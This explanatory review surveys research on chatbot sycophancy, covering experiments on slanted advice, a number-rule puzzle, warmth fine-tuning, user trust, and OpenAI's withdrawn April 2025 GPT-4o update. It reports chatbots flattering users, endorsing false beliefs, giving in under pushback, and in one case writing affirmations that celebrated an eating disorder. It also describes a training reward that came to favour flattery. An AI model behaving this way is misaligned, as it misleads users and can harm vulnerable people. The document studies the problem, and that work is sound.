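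Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, a marginally significant difference. Since even the ordinary chatbot took the user's side, these ratings don't show that people would prefer no flattery at all.

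The ordinary chatbot was also fairly typical. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and about three quarters were less slanted than the chatbot in the experiment. The researchers found no trend towards more slant since 2024.

### How a user could subtract the slant

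Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple mathematical model of how slanted advice could bring people together. Suppose two people are deciding how much of $1,000 to invest, and one favours $700 while the other favours $300. The chatbot's information points to $500, but it shifts its advice by $100 towards each user's leaning, suggesting $600 to the first person and $400 to the second.

If both people expect a slant of $100, they can undo it. The first subtracts $100 and the second adds $100, so both arrive at $500. If they then give this figure a weight of one quarter and their own opinion three quarters, the first invests 0.75 × $700 + 0.25 × $500 = $650 and the second invests $350. The gap between them has shrunk from $400 to $300.

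In general, if w is the weight that users give to the chatbot's information, then:

change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

The slant counts twice because it pushes the two people in opposite directions. If users expect the right amount of slant, the first term is zero and the gap always shrinks. The table applies the formula to the same two people.

| Actual slant | Slant users expect | Amounts invested | Gap |
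|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $650 and $350 | $300 |
| $100 | None | $675 and $325 | $350 |
| $300 | $100 | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| $300 | None | $725 and $275 | $450 |

The model accounts for the main results. An ordinary chatbot is about as slanted as people expect, so their choices converge, but a more sycophantic one is more slanted than they expect, so their choices converge less or not at all.

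However, the second row of the table shows that people who take the advice at face value still move closer together, because $600 is nearer the middle than $700. In this example, the gap grows only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than $200, half the original gap. The convergence in the experiment is therefore weak evidence that people were correcting for the advice's slant.

Conlon and Schwardmann find further support in the results for regular users. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, but by only 0.10 among the rest. Regular users may have learned how much slant to expect. But according to the formula, that alone would have given them the same advantage with the more sycophantic chatbot, and the two groups' results with that chatbot were almost identical.

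Regular users may instead have given the chatbot's information more weight. They did rate the conversations as more useful. In the formula, a larger w magnifies a chatbot's effect, so it would make little difference for the more sycophantic chatbot, which had almost no effect. The estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter.

### What the user has to know

To decode advice in this way, users must know that the chatbot is slanting it towards their own opinion. Participants in the experiment could guess this fairly easily, because the opening message stated their leaning. In ordinary use, people may reveal their opinion without noticing. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people using search engines chose terms that reflected their existing beliefs and did not recognise those terms as biased.

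Users must also know how large the slant usually is, and this may differ between subjects. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, cite a test in which models gave in to mistaken users more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. They also offer a theoretical explanation for such differences, in which a company wants its chatbot to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the ones the company advertises. If users check surprising answers much more often than agreeable ones, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what users already believe. The size of the shift depends on how reliable the chatbot is on the topic, which users don't know.

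In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, a user should give advice less weight if its slant is unpredictable, which also means learning less from it. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), even a simulated user who reasons perfectly and knows that the chatbot may flatter can be misled.

The model also treats slant as an amount added to a number. Real advice is mostly arguments and facts, and if the chatbot leaves some out, users can't recover them by subtracting the slant.

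### The number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths studied this kind of omission with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason gave to 29 people in 1960. He told them that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only six people got it right at their first attempt. Most tested sets that fitted their own guess, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers going up by 2". These sets also fitted the true rule, so each success seemed to confirm a guess that was too narrow.

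In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot supplied the examples. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically what happens if the chatbot draws its examples from the user's guess instead of the true rule.

Suppose that after seeing 2-4-6, a user gives a 70% chance to a narrow rule, "even numbers going up by 2", and 30% to the true rule, "any even numbers". Suppose also that one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by 2. An unbiased chatbot shows a random set of even numbers, so nine times out of ten the user sees something like 12-4-20 and can discard the narrow rule.

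A sycophantic chatbot asks for the user's guess and shows an example that fits it. If the user names the narrow rule, the chatbot might show 8-10-12. Under the narrow rule an example that goes up by 2 is certain, while under the true rule it has a probability of only 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the user's confidence in the narrow rule should therefore rise from 70% to:

(0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 96%

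The user has become much surer of a wrong answer, and their only mistake was to assume that the example came from the true rule.

Suppose 100 people start with these beliefs, and 70 name the narrow rule and 30 the true one. The 70 all see an example that goes up by 2, and so do about 3 of the 30. These 73 people become 96% confident in the narrow rule, while the other 27 see an example that rules it out. Average confidence in the narrow rule is 0.73 × 96% = 70%, the same as before.

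The chatbot's knowledge of the true rule did not help the 27 people who found it. If the narrow rule had been true, the chatbot would have shown them the same examples, and they would have become certain of a false one.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let p(h) be the user's belief in a hypothesis h before seeing an example d, and let h* be the hypothesis that the user names. Then:

average new belief in h = Σ_d [p(d | h) p(h) / Σ_h′ p(d | h′) p(h′)] × [Σ_h* p(d | h*) p(h*)]

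The first bracket is the user's new belief in h after seeing d, by Bayes' rule. The second is the probability that the chatbot shows d, which equals the denominator of the first, so the two cancel and leave Σ_d p(d | h) p(h), which is p(h). An unbiased chatbot shows d with a probability that depends on the true rule, so the terms don't cancel, and with enough examples the user's belief settles on the hypothesis that best predicts them.

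The cancellation works only if people name hypotheses in proportion to how strongly they believe them. If all 100 people instead named the rule they considered most likely, they would all become 96% confident in the narrow rule, and average belief would move away from the truth.

### What people did with the examples

In the experiment, 557 people completed three rounds of a number puzzle with GPT-5.1. In each round they saw three numbers, guessed the rule behind them and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The researchers gave different groups different versions of the chatbot.

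| Examples after the first | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Left to the default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule only a fifth as often as people who saw random examples, yet their confidence rose. Most people who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell sharply, so they at least learned that they didn't know the answer.

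Random examples also seem to have worked better than examples chosen to contradict the user. This may be because a contradicting example can rule out one wrong guess without ruling out a similar one. For instance, the sequence 2-8-14 disproves "going up by 2" but still fits "even numbers in increasing order".

The default chatbot's results resembled those of the chatbot designed to confirm guesses, but this doesn't prove that the default was adapting to each user. It might have shown 8-10-12 to almost anyone, because that is an obvious set of even numbers. Batista and Griffiths call the two discovery rates statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to 12 percentage points, which is a lot when both rates are below 10%. Praise does not seem to have been the main problem, because 11.8% of people found the rule with a fifth version instructed to make them feel intelligent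 and correct.

About 16% of people who saw random examples dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples confirmed their guesses. If the dropouts were mostly people who were stuck, the 29.5% success rate is somewhat too high. Counting them all as failures would lower it to roughly 25%, still far above the default chatbot's rate.

### Novices with a practical problem

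In *Invisible Saboteurs*, a small study of programming, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a more realistic task. They asked 24 students, who knew the basics of the subject but were not experts, to improve two faulty machine-learning programs. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other, in varying order.

Students averaged 5% improvement with the sycophantic chatbot and 49% with the corrective one, where 100% meant fixing all the planted errors. They brought similar misconceptions to both, but the sycophantic chatbot tended to confirm them and supply code for problems that didn't exist. One student spent several turns trying to get irrelevant code to run and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

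The students rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful and reliable. In interviews, only 7 of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy, and 12 noticed no difference. Some blamed themselves, such as a student who thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions.

Sycophancy misled students who used chatbots often less than it misled other students, but the frequent users were no more likely to notice it. They may have habits that protect them even when they can't say what was wrong with an answer, though the study had too few students to be sure.

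The gap between the two chatbots is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. Before either chatbot replied, another model with access to the solutions identified the student's misconceptions. The corrective chatbot therefore had more information about the student's mistakes than an ordinary chatbot would, while the sycophantic one had instructions to go along with them.

### New information and missing information

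The results probably differed partly because the chatbot in the thirty decisions told people things they hadn't considered. About 38% of its arguments went against the user's leaning, and it did useful calculations. One participant was inclined to pay little into a shared fund that would grow by 20% and then be split among three people. The chatbot worked out that each dollar paid in would return only 40 cents to the contributor, but that everyone would gain if all three paid in fully. It suggested a middle course, and the participant contributed $1.61 out of $3.

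The wider data fit this explanation. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. Choices didn't converge more in longer conversations, so extra time to think probably wasn't the cause. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't control what came up in each conversation.

In the number puzzle, an example such as 8-10-12 also gave people new numbers, but it didn't help them tell a narrow guess from the true rule. For that, they needed a set that broke the pattern they had in mind, and the chatbot seems to have seldom supplied one.

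Missing information may also be easier to notice in a decision. Someone choosing between savings and shares knows that there is a case for each, and can ask about the risks if the chatbot has mentioned only the returns. A user who knows that chatbots normally give three arguments in favour for every two against could even treat that ratio as neutral. But someone working on the number puzzle who has never thought of "any even numbers" has no reason to ask for a set such as 12-4-20. Similarly, the novice programmers didn't know which errors to look for. Neither of the larger experiments varied how easy it was to notice an omission, so this explanation is untested.

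### Choices, beliefs and comparison groups

Another difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann's main result concerns what people chose, while Batista and Griffiths asked what people believed and how strongly. A chatbot can make someone surer of a decision without changing it. In the thirty-decision experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot increased the gap between the two groups' confidence in their original leanings by 0.12 standard deviations but left the gap in their choices about the same.

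This does not explain the results for the ordinary chatbots. In the thirty decisions, the ordinary chatbot did not widen the gap between the two groups' confidence, and may have narrowed it slightly. People became more certain of their final decisions, but they also became more accurate on the tasks with correct answers. In the number puzzle, people's confidence rose even though very few of them had found the rule.

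Average choices can also hide individual harm. If a chatbot persuades many people to moderate a hasty choice and a few to make a bad one, the two groups being compared may still converge on average. The accuracy results are reassuring about the average user, but they cover only seven tasks.

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a slanted chatbot with no chatbot, while Batista and Griffiths compared a slanted chatbot with an unbiased source of examples. Slanted advice can be better than no advice and still worse than balanced advice. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared their two chatbots with each other, the more slanted one produced less convergence, which is consistent with the harm from slant in the number puzzle.

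Wason's participants can't serve as the missing no-chatbot group for the new puzzle, because their rule was different and they chose their own tests. People working alone on the new puzzle might also have tested only sets that fitted their guesses, and done no better than those with the default chatbot. For the thirty decisions, there was no comparison group whose chatbot gave both sides their due weight.

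## Warm and friendly chatbots: does tone change what people accept?

A chatbot can also change its tone without changing the facts it gives. Companies have been making chatbots friendlier, partly because many people use them for comfort and company. This could harm users in two ways. A model trained to be warm might make more mistakes, and a warm tone might lead people to accept mistakes they would otherwise have caught.

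### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the first possibility on five models: GPT-4o, Qwen-32b, Mistral Small and two sizes of Llama. They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies with more empathy, informality and validation but the same content. They then fine-tuned each model, which means they trained the finished model further on this small set of warmer replies. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

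The researchers gave the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were higher by an average of 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 points for trivia to 8.6 for medicine. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026), most models reply that the idea that coughing can prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

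The article's abstract gives a much larger increase of 10 to 30 points, probably for the worst combinations of model and prompt. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate".

Warm models performed worst relative to the original models when users expressed sadness. The gap grew to 11.9 points when a question came with a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap.

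Warm models also agreed more with users' false beliefs. When users suggested a wrong answer, such as London as the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap was already about seven points when users suggested nothing, so extra agreement accounts for only about four of the 11 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often, so a company that ran only such tests could miss the problem. They gave shorter replies, but accounting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

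Fine-tuning can make a model worse whatever the examples contain, so the researchers' most important check was to fine-tune three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Depending on the model and test conditions, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had effects similar to those of warm fine-tuning, but smaller and less consistent.

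### Warmth or the training data?

If training on the old conversations had made the models less accurate but the cold, concise style had offset the loss, the cold models would have looked unharmed. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a comparison with models trained on the same kind of conversations in their original tone. The study tested three models and used 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as the earlier study. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the tests that both studies used.

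| Test | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medicine | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Training on the unaltered conversations lowered scores on these tests as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the long, casual conversations used in training and the single questions used in the tests.

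This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't refute it. The second study used multiple-choice tests for misconceptions and medicine, while Ibrahim and colleagues let models answer in their own words. It also used ten times as much training data, and damage from that data could have hidden a smaller effect of tone. The first study still shows that warm models made more errors than cold ones after training on the same conversations, but it can't show how much of the difference came from warmth increasing errors and how much from coldness reducing them.

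In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, and most of the damage disappeared. Models trained to be warm on every subject still did worse on one test, which measured whether they would contradict, under pressure, statements they otherwise gave as true. Their honesty scores fell by 9 to 23 points. Another version was direct about mathematics, firm where users might expect agreement and warm when giving emotional support. For all three models, it scored higher on this test than the uniformly warm version. The test had only 125 questions, but the results suggest that warmth is riskier when a model uses it everywhere.

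### Do people accept more errors from a warm chatbot?

*The Decision to Verify* tested the second possibility by giving people the same answers in different tones. Each of the 199 participants answered six hard factual questions with four options each, and saw a chatbot's answer to every question, three of them right and three wrong. The warm chatbot's answers were the neutral ones rewritten with "Amazing question!" at the start, emotional words, emojis and a friendly closing line. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

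When the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version were more likely to choose its answer (p = 0.03), with estimated odds about twice as high. At that rate, someone who would accept half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two thirds of the warm one's. Yet people with the warm chatbot did not score significantly lower on these questions. This is possible because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of the two other wrong options.

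The researchers emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may have made people more willing to accept the chatbot's answers, right or wrong. If so, it would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance, and a warm chatbot that was usually right could improve people's overall accuracy.

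Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it. Four of them held it against the chatbot, including one who complained that it was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The researchers conclude that warmth influences people without their noticing. That would fit older research showing that people are poor at detecting their own biases, though participants may have had more important reasons to report.

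### Who checks, and does it help?

Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a non-AI website for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. But most participants (115) wrote that they checked in some circumstances and not in others.

People were no more likely to check other sources when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and its tone had no detectable effect on whether they checked. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. People consulted websites more when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot, but they were poor judges of which questions were too hard. Believing a question was too hard helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones, and overall it slightly lowered their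 accuracy.

Visiting more websites did not predict accuracy, probably in large part because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. The chatbot's wrong answer to each question was the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of elephants became better known. Someone checking the answer "elephants" could easily find a page that agreed, and the researchers argue that participants often treated one such page as enough. Web searches would probably help more on questions where most sources are right.

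Consulting another AI did predict accuracy, and the researchers suggest it as a way to check answers. But although people who generally used more AI sources were more accurate than people who used fewer, the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used more. The higher accuracy may therefore come from these people's other habits or skills rather than from consulting another AI.

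People who were more familiar with AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more often. They may have been better at judging what they found. The sample was unusual, however, because most people who began the survey left after learning they had to install the browser extension.

### When a neutral tone persuades more

The same researchers, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, found in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) that warmth can make a chatbot less persuasive. In their experiment, 407 people in Britain read about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated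 the risks.

The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it added praise, greetings and emojis, for some it added analogies from their job, studies or hobbies, and for some it did both. The plain version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only analogies weakened this effect by about seven points. With both, the assistant was about as persuasive as the plain version.

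Tone made no detectable difference to the decision itself. Of the people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer, so these figures measure how much the assistant influenced people, not whether they accepted its errors. They do show that an assistant can turn people against expert advice without a warm tone. Cheng and colleagues also found that a warm style did not significantly change how people judged a personal conflict.

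Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, or made its attempt to persuade more obvious. These explanations are untested, and neither warmth nor the analogies significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant. Familiarity with AI also had a different effect than in the earlier experiment. People who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it.

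### Friendly agreement and quiet agreement

People can become suspicious of a warm chatbot when it also agrees with them. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions praised the user and two kept a neutral, professional tone. In each pair, one version adopted the user's opinion after hearing it, and the other kept presenting both sides. The table shows how authentic participants found each version on a seven-point scale.

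| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Users found a complimentary chatbot less authentic if it also agreed with them, but found a neutral one more authentic if it agreed. In their comments, 26 people whose chatbot both praised and agreed with them expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". Some people with the neutral, agreeing chatbot took its agreement as a compliment to their reasoning. One did not think the chatbot's programming was the reason it agreed, and explained, "I think I was making good points".

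Sun and Wang report that trust followed the same pattern, because people trusted chatbots more when they seemed authentic. Authenticity was only one of the factors linked to trust in their analysis. Compliments also made a chatbot feel more like a social companion, and agreement provoked less irritation and resistance. Both effects were linked to greater trust. The friendly, agreeing chatbot therefore lost trust by seeming insincere but may have regained some of it in these other ways.

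The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) reports Sun's conclusion that people often recognise excessive flattery but find it much harder to detect a chatbot that adapts its opinions in a neutral tone. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because people can find a chatbot authentic and still notice that it has changed its position. In fact, participants rated the agreeing chatbots as more adaptable than the balanced ones (4.58 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale).

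The neutral, agreeing chatbot may also have done the most to keep people's opinions from weakening. Among its users who started with a positive or negative view, 72.9% held that view at least as strongly after the conversation, compared with 67.9% for the complimentary chatbot that agreed and about 60% or less for the two balanced ones. These differences are only suggestive because the comparison was exploratory, and most people's attitudes changed little or not at all.

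All three experiments may understate the effects of warmth because they compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a friendlier one. On seven-point scales, people rated the neutral chatbots 4.78 for warmth in the experiment on checking and 4.49 in the one on flood barriers. In Sun and Wang's experiment, people rated the neutral chatbots 4.81 for complimentary manner and the complimentary ones only 4.97. None of the experiments can show what would happen if a chatbot had no warmth.

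### Can a chatbot be both warm and accurate?

Some warmth in a chatbot is desirable. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, imagine a user who believes the earth is flat and whose peers have just humiliated them for it. A chatbot that agrees in order to comfort them is sycophantic, but one that lectures them on physics and ignores the humiliation also fails them. The best reply would acknowledge the painful experience and state firmly that the earth is round. A test that counts all sympathy as sycophancy would penalise this reply and could encourage companies to build colder chatbots.

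Some users like a chatbot that compliments them and also presents both sides. In Sun and Wang's study, such a chatbot seemed about as authentic to participants as a neutral one that agreed with them. One participant liked that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints".

Warmer replies don't always come with more agreement. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models a short description of the user's background and personality, which generally made the models more emotionally validating. The models also became more likely to question the user's framing of the problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates.

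Simple instructions can preserve accuracy, but they do not eliminate sycophancy. When Shi and colleagues told a small version of GPT-4o to be warm all the time, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. Its best trivia score, across the eight sets of instructions they tried, came when they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. Even with the most effective instructions, it gave sycophantic answers 89% of the time on a test designed to provoke them.

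Staying both warm and accurate is even harder in longer conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user repeated requests, pushed back or appealed to personal experience. They gave each model separate scores for keeping to the evidence and for acknowledging the user's feelings. The models often gave in under pressure, and became cold and dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but did not test this.

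## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: what ratings missed and users noticed

Researchers have deliberately made chatbots more flattering to study the effects. OpenAI did so accidentally in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was too flattering and agreed with people too readily. OpenAI published a first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. Both are the company's own account, and neither gives figures for its tests.

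### What changed in training

When OpenAI trains a model on feedback, it scores the answers with several "reward signals", such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of the user.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. The company's early conclusion was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

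An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are:

honest reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply scores higher once w, the weight on user ratings, is above one third. If two changes each moved 0.2 of the weight to user ratings, neither alone would make training favour flattery, but together they would, because they would bring w to 0.4.

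### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

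The only warning came from employees who try out each new model by talking to it. Some of them thought the update "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite their vague unease because the numbers were good, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the test results over its testers' doubts. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their doubts deserved at the time.

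### A few days in public

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

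By then the flattery was a big story, and several journalists had contacted Willison about it. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one person complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and wrote that the model called people brilliant, visionary and even divine. Some replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for them.

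These complaints and the A/B test could both be accurate, even though they seem to conflict. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users had complained, that would have been 50,000 people, but too small a share of users to affect an average rating. Most people may have liked most of the replies they saw, while a small minority recognised a pattern.

A thumbs-up records only that one person liked one reply. People who complained in public could also remember how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, read other people's examples and test it with absurd prompts.

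OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early. It said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce small updates, give users a choice of personalities and base training more on long-term satisfaction.

### How users notice flattery

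Complaints continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. The researchers found the posts, which date from July to December 2025, by searching for 73 terms such as "flattery" and "agreeableness".

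Users found it easiest to spot praise at the start of a reply, such as "Perfect" or "Beautiful", however ordinary the question. They also mentioned exaggerated enthusiasm for their ideas, answers that changed with the wording of a question, and ChatGPT giving in whenever they objected. One user wrote that it always told them they were correct when they pushed back, although they knew they were sometimes wrong.

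Some users tested ChatGPT themselves. A start-up founder proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all. Others asked about work whose quality they already knew, or pretended to be someone else. Some gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or checked the answers against books and web searches.

Proposing a bad idea is a good test for flattery because the user knows in advance what an honest reply would be. Pretending to be someone else is also useful, since it can show how far the answer depends on who is asking. Comparing chatbots is less conclusive because the second one may also flatter the user. Looking for contradictions is less conclusive too, because a chatbot that contradicts itself may simply be unreliable.

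Memory may be the weakest basis for comparison. One user recalled the April version of GPT-4o as objective and versions after May as too agreeable. But OpenAI says it released the flattering version in late April and had restored an earlier one by May. The user may have been thinking of a later update, but people can also misremember when a chatbot changed.

Whichever comparison people use, they make it only if they already suspect a problem.

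### What users do about it

About 8% of the discussions included instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic. Some people told it to challenge their reasoning. Others found that it responded better when they described the behaviour they wanted than when they listed what to avoid. One user recommended asking neutral questions, such as what the benefits and drawbacks of bananas are. Saying that a banana made you ill and then asking whether bananas cause allergies reveals the answer you expect and encourages ChatGPT to agree.

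Other users skipped the compliments, switched to another chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Skipping compliments saves time but may offer little protection, since attitudes in the political experiment by Rathje and colleagues became more extreme because of one-sided facts. Noshin and colleagues relied on users' written accounts of their methods and did not test whether the methods worked.

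Many users liked the behaviour. The researchers estimate that about 10.0% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about it and 9.5% negative ones, though these are rough figures based on counting words. Some people valued the validation while dealing with trauma or loneliness. But it could also harm users when they recognised the flattery. One user had been convinced that a project would succeed, then gave it up after realising that this confidence came from flattery.

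People who post about sycophancy are not typical users. Reddit's users tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the general population. The search terms also selected people already discussing sycophancy, so the study probably missed users who had never noticed it. The study shows how some people detect sycophancy, but not how many do or how often their suspicions are right. When Bo and colleagues gave 24 students both a sycophantic and a corrective chatbot, half noticed no difference.

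### An early experiment with obvious flattery

Before the GPT-4o update, Carro (2024) tested in *Flattering to Deceive* whether people trust a chatbot less when its sycophancy is obvious. The 100 participants each answered three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. They guessed first, then consulted either ordinary ChatGPT or a version designed to agree with them, and gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

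Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answer on all three questions. Only 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version did so. Even this number probably overstates their trust, because when a chatbot always agrees, following its advice just means keeping one's own answer. Among people who did not learn the correct answers, 16 followed the sycophantic version every time, yet 15 of them said it was unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve said this was because it tended to agree with them.

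On a trust questionnaire, however, trust in the sycophantic version fell significantly only among people who had learned the correct answers. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop among those who received no feedback.

Carro acknowledges that the flattery was highly exaggerated. Many participants thought the behaviour was abnormal and blamed the special version or the prompt they had to enter. Carro also excluded 70 people, some because their chatbot had answered accurately instead of agreeing, which removed some of the less blatant cases. The experiment shows that people can distrust crude agreement on factual questions, but sycophancy in ordinary use is usually harder to see.

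### What approval measures

The A/B test before the GPT-4o update measured whether people liked the new version. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared this kind of approval with reliability. The study used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to be objective, one told to be mildly sycophantic and one told to be strongly sycophantic. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement but stay respectful.

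All four did about equally well on a standard knowledge test. The researchers then tested them on different questions, with a simulated user repeatedly arguing for a wrong answer. In a separate experiment, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on two emails they had written, and an AI model graded their drafts from 0 to 5.

| Version | Right answers, no pressure | Right answers, under pressure | Average improvement in emails |
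|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between the versions. The tasks were fairly easy, such as complaining about noisy neighbours, and most participants rated their English as advanced, so better feedback may not have been able to improve the emails much.

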